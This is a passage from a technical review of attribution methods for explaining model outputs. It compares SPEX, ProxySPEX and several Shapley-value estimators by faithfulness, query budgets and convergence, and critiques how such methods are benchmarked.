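| | 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.90 (two) | 0.93 |
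| | 128–255 | 0.63 | too slow | 0.82 |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | too slow | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 (two) | 0.58 |
| | 256–511 | 0.43 | too slow | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.84 (four) | 0.87 |
| | 16–31 | 0.39 | 0.72 (three) | 0.67 |
| | 64–127 | 0.53 | too slow | 0.63 |

Methods that list every interaction do about as well as SPEX, and sometimes better, where such a list is feasible. SPEX is most useful on longer inputs, though its lead over LIME on film reviews shrinks from 0.26 for reviews of 32–63 words to 0.12 for those of more than a thousand. One likely reason is that b stays at 8, so the number of bins does not grow with the input. On the longest reviews, SPEX found only 82 coefficients on average, far fewer than the number of words, and still predicted the output better than an additive surrogate.

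Kang and colleagues also tested smaller budgets, with b = 6 (4,032 to 10,752 queries) and b = 4 (1,008 to 2,688). They report that SPEX often stayed ahead of additive and pairwise surrogates, while surrogates with groups of three or four often had too few samples for a good fit. For example, an input with 20 sentences has 1,350 groups of up to three, but its b = 4 budget is 1,344 queries. That is close to the worst number for plain regression, and a ridge penalty can reduce the problem but not remove it.

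### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy assumption

ProxySPEX replaces the code with an ordinary machine-learning model trained to imitate the large model on masked versions of a single input.

1. Draw masks by fair coin flips and query the large model on each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the ones before it. Cross-validation chooses their number, depth and learning rate.
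3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients, which is exact and needs no further queries, and keep the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set on film reviews and captioned photographs.
4. Estimate the chosen coefficients again by regression on the same queries, if cross-validation shows that this reduces the error.

A decision tree represents an interaction as a path. If it checks whether "never" remains and then, on that branch, whether "fails" remains, its output can depend on both words together. A tree that outputs 1 if both words remain and 0 otherwise converts into four coefficients of size 1/4, one each for the constant, the two words and the pair.

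Trees grow greedily, choosing each new split to reduce the error as much as possible at that step. They therefore find an interacting pair most easily if at least one of its words matters on its own. Butler and colleagues call interactions hierarchical if large coefficients for big groups come with large coefficients for the smaller groups inside them. When interactions are hierarchical, a tree can build up from single words instead of searching all pairs and triples.

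To test the assumption, they measured the **direct subset rate**. They took the k groups of features with the largest coefficients. For each group, they removed one feature at a time and computed the share of the resulting smaller groups that were also in the top k. The rate is the average of these shares over the k groups. For example, if the top four groups are the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three score 1. The last scores ½ because {1} is in the top four and {3} is not, so the rate is 7/8.

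On 20 film reviews and 20 captioned photographs, the rate was above 80% for every k tested. That supports the assumption, but less strongly than it may appear. A single feature scores 1 whenever the empty group is on the list, so a model with no interactions would have a rate of 100%. The coefficients also came from SPEX, which was run until its R² exceeded 0.9 and whose decoder has the most trouble with large groups. The two models were DistilBERT for the reviews and CLIP, which matches images with captions, for the photographs, and neither generates text.

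A stricter measure, which counts a group only if all of its subsets are also in the top k, is less open to the first objection. Its value fell somewhat as k grew, but Butler and colleagues still judged it strong evidence for hierarchy.

### The budget experiment

Butler and colleagues gave each method α × n × log₂ n masks, where n is the number of features and α is 2, 4, 6 or 8. For 100 features, that is about 1,300 to 5,300 queries. The scaling is a rule of thumb from sparse recovery theory. If the number of important interactions grows in proportion to n, and finding each one takes queries proportional to log n, the total grows like n log n.

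The test inputs were film reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and photographs with captions. The captioned photographs had 60 to 85 features, made up of 48 image patches plus the words. For DROP and HotpotQA, the paper's main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters but its appendix lists one with 3 billion, so the model's size is unclear. R² was computed on 1,000 test masks per input.

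ProxySPEX beat LASSO even at limited budgets, and its lead grew with α because LASSO's score levelled off. On average, its R² was about 15% to 25% higher. SPEX became competitive with LASSO only at large α. This result is less favorable to SPEX than the earlier report that it often beat linear methods with b = 4. For a 400-word review, b = 4 means 2,208 queries and α = 2 means about 6,900, so SPEX did worse here even with about three times as many queries. Its earlier wins may have come mainly from shorter inputs, where the same number of bins is more effective.

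Butler and colleagues conclude that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth of SPEX's queries for equally faithful explanations. The speedup was smaller, about threefold on film reviews and fivefold on captioned photographs, because fitting the trees also takes time.

In a repeat of the SPEX paper's removal test with α = 8, removing the features ProxySPEX chose changed the output more than removing those LASSO chose on all four data sets. SPEX's choices had a larger effect than LASSO's only on film reviews.

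None of these curves shows where a method starts to beat chance. Even with α = 2, the inputs got 12 to 18 queries per feature, whereas an additive surrogate on similar data does so at roughly 1.2 to 3.4. With 12 queries per feature and a ceiling of 0.5, plain regression is already within 0.05 of its ceiling, so LASSO had almost nothing to gain from larger budgets. The experiment shows that trees are better than an additive surrogate once the surrogate is near its ceiling. At two or three queries per feature, the additive surrogate could be better, since the trees have to estimate more from the same data.

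Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX with a lower ratio of queries to features. The features were 50,000 training images, and each query meant retraining an image classifier on half of them. They used 300,000 retrainings, or six per feature. They report no R² for this case, but they show examples of interactions, such as near-duplicate images that make each other redundant.

### Where the assumptions fail

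Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two words remains and 0 otherwise. Its average output is ½ whether either word is kept or removed. Splitting on one word therefore gives a greedy tree no immediate improvement, so the tree can miss the interaction completely. The model's Fourier expansion has just one nonzero coefficient besides the constant, which SPEX should find easily.

Butler and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind, with ten random groups of five features and no coefficients for the smaller groups inside them, and gradient-boosted trees did badly. On a second artificial model, which included all the smaller groups, the trees far outperformed LASSO, random forests and small neural networks. Whether ProxySPEX works therefore depends on which of these two artificial models the language model resembles on a given input. A user can get a rough indication by holding back a few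 queries and checking whether the trees predict their results.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX fails when the coefficients are not sparse. The model that needs all ten of its features is simple to describe, but it has 1,023 non-constant coefficients of equal size, and any 200 of them would account for only a fifth of the variance. Many of its groups also have more than five features, which is more than the standard decoder can handle.

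Fumagalli and colleagues point out that estimates from trees or sparse Fourier models can stay biased even with unlimited queries if the model being explained has a different form. Additive regression also has the wrong form for most models, but it converges to a known target.

### Evidence from 2026

Several recent papers support the idea that language models use few interactions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduce a model's outputs on all 2^n masks with minimal error. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) also found that a small set of strong interactions dominates, based on 20 prompts for each combination of model and data set. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that there are usually 50 to 150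 such interactions per input.

These papers count AND and OR interactions rather than Fourier coefficients. An AND interaction is active when all of its words remain, and an OR interaction when at least one does. One AND interaction among three words corresponds to eight Fourier coefficients, counting the constant. If all of the 50 to 150 interactions had three words, they could require 400 to 1,200 Fourier coefficients, less any overlap. The percentages don't carry over to long inputs either, because 3% of 2^100 is about 4 × 10^28. The results therefore make sparsity plausible but don't show that SPEX has enough bins.

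Kang and colleagues still use Fourier coefficients because computing AND interactions can amplify noise in the model's outputs. The effect of an AND interaction among k words is 2^k times a sum of Fourier coefficients, so the amplification can grow with the size of the group. They say that an earlier method of theirs, which searched for AND interactions directly, failed in practice for this reason.

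The study by Thies and colleagues is the closest thing to an outside test of ProxySPEX, though it isn't fully independent because two of them also wrote *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* with three of the people behind SPEX. They propose a rival, ProxySHAP, which also fits boosted trees but computes the interactions from them with a faster exact formula. It can then estimate the trees' errors and correct for them. On 54 data sets, ProxySHAP came closer to the true interaction values than ProxySPEX did, often by orders of magnitude. The correction helped mostly with fewer than 30 features. On larger inputs, it could make estimates of higher-order interactions worse because the noise it added outweighed the bias it removed.

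That benchmark measures the distance from a chosen target and doesn't test whether modeling interactions justifies the extra queries. A smaller experiment by Thies and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They explained CLIP's scores for 30 image-caption pairs, using 100 to 10,000 queries for each, and measured how well the surrogates predicted CLIP's outputs on 1,000 random masks. ProxySHAP needed substantially fewer queries than ProxySPEX to predict equally well, and at low budgets it also beat a regression on pairwise interactions.

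With roughly 60 to 72 features per input, 100 queries is fewer than two per feature, so this experiment does reach the range where chance matters. But its R² has a different chance level from the usual one, because Thies and colleagues divide the squared error by the sum of the squared outputs without first subtracting the mean output. Always predicting the mean output therefore scores above zero unless that mean is zero, and scores 0.8 if the mean is twice the standard deviation. The curves can be used to rank the methods against each other, but a positive score doesn't show that a method has beaten a constant prediction. The experiment also has no additive baseline.

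In their other experiments, shallow trees did best with few queries, and deeper trees helped only when there were many. On inputs with more than 1,000 features, ProxySHAP's estimates were better with 2,000 trees of depth 3 than with the usual 100 trees of depth 6, but the same change did not help ProxySPEX.

### Single scores or combinations

A user who wants only one number per feature has less reason to model interactions. A feature's Banzhaf value depends on a single Fourier coefficient, which is the same whether or not the surrogate also has terms for pairs and triples. Modelling interactions can make the estimate less noisy, since additive regression treats them as noise, but this benefit is small once there are a dozen queries per feature.

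The extra terms are more useful for predicting what would happen if several features changed together. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still got the question wrong 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever".

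*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a later summary of the work, describes a test of the two explanations. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. The test used only one prompt. Changing four words also alters the puzzle more than changing two, so a control that replaced four other words would strengthen the evidence. Still, the test used new wordings instead of more masks, and the combination that SPEX had identified was the one that changed the answer.

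## How quickly do Shapley estimates converge, and does that make them faithful?

Researchers who develop Shapley estimators usually judge them by how close the estimates come to the exact Shapley values after a given number of queries. This doesn't measure how well the exact values describe the model. Exact Shapley values can have a negative R² on random masks, so even the fastest estimator may converge to an unfaithful explanation.

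### What a smaller error does to R²

The standard measure of estimation error is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of (φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ)² over the n features, where φ̂ᵢ is the estimate and φᵢ is the exact Shapley value. Dividing the total squared error by the sum of the squared Shapley values gives the normalized error (NMSE), which can be compared across models with different output scales.

The earlier film-review example, f = x + 0.2x(1 − x), shows how little this error can matter for R². Every word in a 1,500-word review has a Shapley value of 1/1,500. Suppose the estimates are wrong for individual words but still add up to 1, as the exact values do.

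| NMSE of the estimates | R² | R² with a new constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | −14.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −14.1 | 0.90 |
| 0 (exact values) | −14.0 | above 0.999 |

Replacing very bad estimates with exact ones raises R² only from −15 to −14. KernelSHAP and most of its successors force the attributions to add up to f(N) − f(∅) at any budget, so better estimates can't remove the level error. With a corrected constant, R² is one minus the NMSE in this example, so any reduction in the NMSE raises R² by the same amount.

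An inaccurate estimate can even be more faithful than the exact Shapley values. For the model that needs all ten of its features, the exact values have an NMSE of 0 and an R² of −280. Setting all ten values to zero and using the model's mean output as the constant gives an NMSE of 1 and an R² of 0.

A list of zeros has an NMSE of 1 on any model, but that isn't always the right chance level. Two queries, one on the full input and one on the empty input, are enough to give every feature an equal share of the difference between the two outputs. If four features have Shapley values of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, equal shares of 0.25 have an NMSE of 0.34, even though they don't distinguish between the features. In the film-review example, equal shares would be exact.

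### From single changes to regression

**Permutation sampling** adds the features one at a time, as in the definition of the Shapley value, but averages over only a few random orders. Each order of n features takes n − 1 new queries, because all orders share the empty and the full input. With 100 features, 1,000 queries cover about ten orders, so each estimate averages ten changes in the model's output. A query contributes to the estimates of at most two features, the one just added and the one added next.

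Maximum sample reuse (MSR) uses every query to estimate every feature's Shapley value. For each feature, it multiplies each output by a positive weight if the mask keeps the feature and a negative weight if it doesn't, then averages the results. These estimates are noisier than ones based on changes between outputs, because they depend on whole outputs.

KernelSHAP also uses every query for every feature, but it fits a regression, which removes much of that noise. Its usual version draws masks in proportion to their Shapley weights, so with 100 features, about 20% of its masks keep either one feature or 99. **LeverageSHAP**, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, instead draws masks in proportion to their leverage scores, which measure how much the regression's result depends on each observation. This makes every mask size equally likely, so only about 2% of the masks keep one feature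 or 99. LeverageSHAP then reweights the outputs so that the regression still estimates the Shapley values.

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) restates a guarantee for this kind of sampling. With on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) queries, the estimated surrogate's squared error is at most 1 + ε times that of the exact Shapley surrogate, with probability 1 − δ. The guarantee concerns faithfulness, but it measures errors under the Shapley weights and only relative to the exact values. If the exact Shapley surrogate fits the model badly, the estimated one can fit it slightly worse and still meet the guarantee.

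### What the convergence bounds promise

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) splits an estimator's expected squared error into two parts. The leading part is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of queries, so doubling m halves it. The remainder falls faster but can be the larger part when m is small.

Summed over all features, the leading part is of order n/m. Once m is large enough, the remainder is at most of order n² log⁴ n / m² for KernelSHAP and n² log² n / m² for LeverageSHAP, so it becomes negligible when m is well above n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP or n log² n for LeverageSHAP. For 100 features, these expressions come to about 45,000 and 2,100, ignoring unknown constant factors.

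The results assume that the model's output is bounded, that the leading variance grows in proportion to n, and that the regression includes a suitable ridge penalty. They also assume independent masks, which excludes the paired sampling that most newer estimators use. The budgets are sufficient, but smaller ones may work.

Reaching such a budget makes the error predictable but not necessarily small. Suppose the leading part is exactly n/m. With 100 features and 2,100 queries, the total squared error is then about 0.05. If the features share an output of 1 equally, their squared Shapley values sum to only 0.01, so the NMSE is about 5, compared with 1 for a list of zeros.

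Real errors can be much smaller, because the leading part of the error depends on how far the model's output is from the best additive surrogate under the Shapley weights, and is zero for a perfectly additive model. Interactions between features therefore make an additive explanation both less faithful and slower to estimate.

Liu and colleagues use the leading part to design an estimator, EASE. It uses some of its queries on a pilot sample, decides from the results how often to draw each mask size, and then draws the remaining masks. In their experiments, EASE had a lower error than existing estimators with the same number of queries.

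### Why only the odd part of the model matters

Paired sampling queries the model on each mask and on its complement, the mask that keeps exactly the features the first one removes. Researchers had found that this greatly improves Shapley estimates, but they could explain it only for special cases. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli and colleagues give a general explanation by splitting the value function in two:

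f_odd(S) = ½ [ f(S) − f(complement of S) ]

f_even(S) = ½ [ f(S) + f(complement of S) ]

The two parts add up to f(S), and the Shapley values depend only on the first. Any mask that keeps feature i has a complement that removes it. In the Shapley formula for i, the outputs on these two masks have weights of the same size and opposite sign, so the formula uses only the difference between the outputs, and anything they have in common cancels.

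The three-feature models from earlier illustrate the cancellation. The "all" model outputs 1 only if A, B and C all remain, and the "any" model outputs 1 if at least one remains.

| Features kept | Output, "all" | Output, "any" | Odd part of both | Even part, "all" | Even part, "any" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

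The two models have identical odd parts, so each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both. The models differ only in their even parts.

In the Fourier expansion, groups with an odd number of features make up the odd part, and the rest make up the even part. The Banzhaf values therefore also need only the odd part. Paired estimators get their speed by ignoring the even part, which a good predictor needs because it includes the model's mean output and all interactions between pairs. In the "all" model, pairs account for 3/7 of the variance, so a surrogate with the correct mean and a perfect odd part, but no pairs, would have an R² of 4/7. The level error that drives the R² of many Shapley surrogates below zero comes entirely from the even part.

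If a model has no interactions among three or more features, its odd part is additive, so about 2n paired queries are enough to find the exact Shapley values for n features. For 100 features, that is about 200 queries, while a regression with a term for every pair would need more than 5,000.

With pairing, m queries provide only m/2 independent masks. Fumagalli and colleagues note that pairing could therefore do worse than independent sampling, although it did better on every data set they tested with 10,000 queries.

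### Richer surrogates that end in the same n numbers

PolySHAP adds terms for groups of features to KernelSHAP's regression. It then divides each group's coefficient equally among the features in the group and adds each share to that feature's own coefficient. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that this gives the exact Shapley values once PolySHAP has queried every mask, whichever groups it includes. With fewer queries, the extra terms can account for interactions that would otherwise act as noise.

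When PolySHAP includes all pairs, it targets the same surrogate as Faith-Shap, which scored −19.14 on short HotpotQA inputs in the SPEX paper. So a surrogate can predict outputs on random masks badly and still be a sound basis for estimating Shapley values.

PolySHAP needs at least as many queries as it has terms, so including every triple of features is impractical for 100 features. Adding pairs of features brings no benefit when each mask is used along with its complement, because KernelSHAP then gives the same estimates without them. Adding triples does help, and in tests on 15 explanation problems with 8 to 101 features, PolySHAP with triples had the lowest error on five, all with 30 features or fewer. With 60 or more features, the budget of up to 20,000 queries was enough for only some of the triples, and the gains were modest.

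**RegressionMSR** fits boosted trees to the queried outputs and computes the trees' exact Shapley values. It then uses MSR to estimate the Shapley values of the trees' errors and adds these to the trees' values. This correction removes the bias that tree-based estimates can otherwise have however many queries are used.

**OddSHAP** uses trees only to choose the terms for a Shapley regression. It queries masks in complementary pairs, fits trees to the outputs, and uses ProxySPEX's method to find the largest Fourier coefficients for groups of three, five or more features. It then runs the regression on the single features and these groups, with ten queries for each term. Below 10n queries, there are too few even for the single features, so OddSHAP returns the trees' Shapley values without a correction. With 100 features, its advantage over other methods therefore cannot begin before 1,000 queries.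 At such low budgets, Fumagalli and colleagues found it roughly level with RegressionMSR or LeverageSHAP.

The next table gives errors from the same paper at larger budgets, averaged over 30 predictions per data set and divided by LeverageSHAP's error. A value below 1 means the method was more accurate than LeverageSHAP.

| | Film reviews | Photographs | Cancer | Health survey | Crime rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
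| Model explained | DistilBERT | vision transformer | trees | trees | trees |
| Features | 14 | 16 | 30 | 79 | 101 |
| Masks evaluated | 1,440 | 1,705 | 2,281 | 5,864 | 11,126 |
| MSR | 9.7 | 3.4 | 690 | 76 | 48 |
| Permutation sampling | 8.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Trees without correction | 4.7 | 1.3 | 13 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.40 | 0.29 | 9.4 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| PolySHAP with triples | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | – | – |
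| Fractional factorial design | 21 | 15 | 0.02 | – | – |
| OddSHAP | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

OddSHAP beat LeverageSHAP on all five data sets, but RegressionMSR beat both on the two neural networks. With 10,000 evaluations, OddSHAP's error was at least six times smaller than LeverageSHAP's on every data set shown, and 62 times smaller on the cancer data. Adding too many interactions made OddSHAP's estimates worse.

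The budgets for the tabular models understate the number of model queries, because Fumagalli and colleagues filled in missing features by averaging the output over 50 rows of data. The 11,126 masks on the crime data therefore mean more than half a million queries. Tree models can run that many quickly, but they would be expensive on a language model behind a paid interface.

All of these methods return only n numbers to the user, even though the trees or interaction terms used to compute those numbers may predict the model's output far better than the numbers do.

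### Choosing each mask from earlier results

The methods above choose masks by a fixed random rule that treats all features alike. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each mask using the earlier outputs. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every mask. The model treats two masks as similar if they differ in few features, and it learns from the outputs how much each feature counts in that comparison. *ShaplEIG* then queries the mask that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values.

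The method's own calculations are slow, so it suits cases where each evaluation already requires heavy computation, such as retraining a model. A single run with 2,048 evaluations could take up to 23 hours. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) reduced this overhead by a factor of 233 to 1,634 with roughly the same accuracy. It models only the odd part, so it chooses masks in complementary pairs and works with half as many observations. It also refits the Gaussian process only when the number of queries reaches a power of two.

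Rundel and colleagues compared ShapleyOG with six non-adaptive estimators on 15 explanation problems with 13 to 111 features, repeating each test 30 times. With 256 to 8,192 queries, ShapleyOG had an average rank of 1.3 to 1.5, compared with 2.0 to 2.6 for OddSHAP, the strongest competitor. In some cases, ShapleyOG reached the same accuracy with about half as many queries.

It had an average rank of 1.0 on the problems with more than 20 features, so it apparently ranked first in every run. Its results on smaller problems were mixed. For film reviews with 14 words, its average rank was 2.9 at 256 queries and 1.7 at 8,192, which is half of all possible masks. On a forest-fire data set with 13 features, its average rank was never better than 3.1.

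Adaptive choice may not explain all of the gain at small budgets. ShapleyOG always starts by querying the empty input, the full input, each feature alone, and the full input with each feature removed, which takes 2n + 2 queries. On the crime data, that is 204 of the first 256 queries, so the method chose only the last 52 adaptively. The Gaussian process itself probably explains much of why ShapleyOG ranks first there.

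Whether the gain is worth the extra computation depends on how long each model query takes. At 0.01 seconds per query, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner. At 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG had the lower error for the same total time. ShapleyOG's own calculations took less than a minute for up to 1,024 queries, even with 111 features, but about 15 minutes for 8,192 queries on the larger problems.

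These times assume that evaluations run one after another. A non-adaptive method can choose all its masks in advance and send them to a model together, while ShapleyOG has to wait for the results of one pair before choosing the next. If an interface can handle 100 requests in parallel, a one-second query effectively takes a non-adaptive method 0.01 seconds, and OddSHAP was faster at that query time. The comparison still holds for a user who pays by the query and doesn't mind waiting.

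### Where the exact values come from

Measuring estimation error requires the exact Shapley values, which are usually impractical to compute. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that exact computation is generally feasible only if an algorithm can exploit the model's structure, as it can for decision trees, linear models, some kernel methods and nearest-neighbour models.

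Estimator tests therefore mostly use two kinds of problem. For text and images, researchers divide the input into about 14 to 16 features and query every mask, which takes 16,384 to 65,536 evaluations. For larger inputs, they explain tree models, because the TreeSHAP algorithm can compute those models' Shapley values directly. Almost all the evidence beyond 20 features comes from tree models, and Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that this favors RegressionMSR, which uses trees as its surrogate.

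Results on trees can be misleading, as the fractional factorial design in the table above shows. This method assumes that groups of five or more features have no joint effect. Its error was about one fiftieth of LeverageSHAP's on the cancer data but 21 times LeverageSHAP's on DistilBERT. Fumagalli and colleagues checked the assumption and found such interactions negligible in the trees but not in the neural networks.

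Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, found a way to test estimators on neural networks with more features. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, needs the model's weights. It works as follows:

1. Start with the set of all masks and compute a guaranteed lower and upper limit for the network's output on any of them, by passing ranges of values through the layers.
2. Turn these limits into limits on each Shapley value.
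3. Split the set in two according to whether the masks keep a particular feature, and compute new, usually tighter limits for each half.
4. Continue splitting the sets with the most remaining uncertainty. When the lower and upper limits meet, the Shapley values are exact.

VeriSHAP saves time when the limits meet for a large set of masks at once. For one handwritten digit divided into 64 regions, it found exact values in 34 seconds, although there are more than 10^19 masks. On tabular data, it found exact values for up to 25 features. It narrowed the values to within 10% of the network's output for one data set with 60 features, but failed to get tight limits on three data sets with fewer features.

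Boetius and colleagues then used the exact values to compare three estimators on tabular networks. LeverageSHAP beat KernelSHAP, as it had in smaller tests. RegressionMSR, which they call TreeMSR, did well on some data sets and poorly on others. They note that this inconsistency was not apparent in earlier tests on large tree models.

The OddSHAP results suggest that the type of model is only part of the explanation. RegressionMSR was the most accurate method on the two neural networks in the table, but its error was more than nine times LeverageSHAP's on the cancer data, where it used trees to explain a tree-based model. A user can't safely choose it for a new model based on its average rank. LeverageSHAP is rarely the best, but its performance varies less.

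None of these tests used inputs nearly as long as a contract with thousands of words, or models nearly as large as current language models. Nobody can compute exact Shapley values at that scale, but faithfulness is easier to measure because it takes only further queries on test masks.

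## What goes wrong when methods are compared at one fixed budget?

Comparisons of attribution methods often give every method the same budget, such as 1,000 queries, and report one score for each. But the ranking can change with the size of the budget, the length of the inputs, what counts as a query and the effort spent on tuning. Several of these problems affected even a 2021 experiment designed with unusual care to equalise computation.

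### A 2021 experiment with equal compute

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) limited each method to about 1,000 passes through the model, counting both forward and backward passes. They explained BERT classifiers on six text data sets, using 500 test inputs from each. Each explanation was a set of tokens, and they tested four set sizes, from 5% to 50% of the text. They scored the explanations by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, measured in percentage points of probability.

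Their baseline was random search, which scores random sets of the required size and keeps the best. They also proposed parallel local search, which starts ten searches from random sets. Each step swaps a token in the set for one outside it and keeps the change only if the score improves.

On five of the data sets, they tested both ordinary models and models also trained on randomly masked texts, giving ten comparisons per score. Local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. On comprehensiveness, its largest lead was 20.8 points over LIME and 17.0 over random search. LIME lost to random search on sufficiency in nine of the ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points, but beat it on comprehensiveness in seven.

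A method can lose to random search and still beat chance. An uninformative explanation is equivalent to one random set, whereas random search reports the best of 1,000. If the scores of random sets were normally distributed, the best of 1,000 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. LIME ranks features without using the score, so it can lose to random search even when it is far above chance, as it was in Delaunay's audit.

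Random search is also close to exhaustive on short inputs. A text of 24 tokens, about the average in the SNLI data set, has only 276 sets of two tokens, and 1,000 draws will find nearly all of them. A text of 279 tokens, the average in FEVER, has more than 10^23 sets of 14. Hase and colleagues could test every set on very short sentences from SST-2, where the highest possible comprehensiveness for ordinary models was 56.3. Random search reached 56.1, and LIME reached 52.4, which is 93% of the maximum. The experiment shows that LIME often misses the best set of tokens, but not that its rankings are uninformative.

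### Equal passes, unequal totals

The search methods used more passes than LIME. Each search finds a set of one size, so Hase and colleagues gave each search method 1,000 passes for each of the four sizes, or 4,000 per score. LIME needed only 1,000 because it ranks all the tokens once, and that ranking gives sets of every size. Hase and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that a user may want only one size. In the supplement, they also cut the searches to 250 passes per size, which makes the totals equal.

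The table shows comprehensiveness for the ordinary models, where higher is better.

| Data set | Average tokens | LIME, 1,000 in total | Random search, 250 per size | Local search, 250 per size | Random search, 1,000 per size | Local search, 1,000 per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 24 | 82.2 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| BoolQ | 120 | 52.0 | 49.5 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
| FEVER | 279 | 33.9 | 29.1 | 25.8 | 32.5 | 37.7 |
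| MultiRC | 315 | 39.8 | 32.3 | 28.4 | 35.3 | 40.0 |
| Evidence Inference | 482 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 41.9 | 42.8 | 56.3 |

With the same total number of queries, LIME beats both searches on the three data sets with the longest texts. Across all six data sets, both scores and both types of model, search did significantly better than LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in 8. The better method depends on whether the user wants one set of tokens or a ranking of all of them. An evaluator can show this by reporting the total number of queries needed to produce everything the user receives.

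### Curves that cross

On FEVER and MultiRC, random search does better than local search at 250 passes per size but worse at 1,000. An evaluator who tested only one of these budgets would miss the reversal. It probably happens because ten local searches share the 250 passes, so each can make only about 25 small changes to its random starting set, while random search tries 250 unrelated sets.

The evidence for this crossing is suggestive at best. The confidence intervals overlap at 250 passes, and random search does significantly better than local search in only one comparison. For the models trained on masked texts, the supplement also plots scores during the search, and local search pulls ahead early.

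Such curves are even more necessary when methods have different default budgets. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, score each region of an image by the share of the output's variance that involves it, alone or together with other regions. They used 3,936 queries per image for their method and 8,000 for RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the model's output. On the image network ResNet50V2, the Sobol method had a deletion score of 0.121 and RISE had 0.127, where lower is better.

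With 492 queries, the Sobol method's score worsened to 0.151. A random order scored 0.235, so the method kept about three-quarters of its advantage over chance with an eighth of the queries. To choose between Sobol and RISE at 500 queries, we would also need RISE's score at 500.

Fel and colleagues plotted how closely each method's ranking at a range of budgets matched its own ranking after 10,000 queries. With 1,000 queries, the rank correlation was 0.8 for the Sobol method and 0.65 for RISE. This correlation measures stability rather than faithfulness, since a method that gave every image the same ranking would score 1 at every budget.

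The effect of a fixed budget also depends on input length. The next table shows what the earlier formulas for averaging and plain regression give for a budget of 1,000 queries and an additive ceiling of 0.5.

| Features | Queries per feature | R², averaging | R², plain regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 900 | 1.1 | −0.40 | −4.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | −1.50 | −0.25 |

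Regression wins at 200 and 2,000 features but loses badly at 900, where the budget is just above the number of features. If a data set mixes lengths, its average score may depend mainly on how many inputs have slightly fewer features than the budget. Evaluators can avoid this by grouping inputs by length, as Kang and colleagues did, and reporting queries per feature.

Comparing methods at several budgets need not take many more model queries than comparing them at one. If a method draws its masks independently, the first 250 of its 1,000 masks are a valid sample for a budget of 250, and the same test masks can be used at both budgets. SPEX is an exception because its masks form a code, so a smaller budget needs a different set.

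### Methods that search for the score itself

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) present LIMA in *Less is More*. LIMA ranks image regions by greedy search. Ordinary greedy search tries adding each remaining region, keeps the one that most improves an objective, and repeats. With 49 regions, a complete ranking takes 1,225 evaluations of the objective. LIMA builds the ranking from both ends, choosing the best region for the top and then one of the eight weakest for the bottom. This reduces the evaluations to 805.

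Each evaluation queries the model on the selected regions and on the rest of the image. Chen and colleagues therefore give upper limits of 1,660 queries for LIMA and 2,500 for greedy search. On ImageBind, a model that handles images and sound, LIMA cut the time per image from 32 to 20 seconds, but its insertion score was lower, at 0.746 compared with 0.810 for greedy search.

LIMA still requires more computation than several rivals. The table gives results for CLIP with a vision transformer. HSIC measures the statistical dependence between each region's mask and the model's output. μFidelity is the correlation between the attributions of removed regions and the drop in the model's output.

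| Method | Queries | Seconds | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 500 | 2.0 | 0.535 | 0.162 | 0.324 |
| HSIC | 500 | 2.5 | 0.440 | 0.157 | 0.323 |
| KernelSHAP | 1,000 | 4.3 | 0.359 | 0.281 | 0.070 |
| LIMA | 1,660 | 8.8 | 0.744 | 0.093 | 0.333 |

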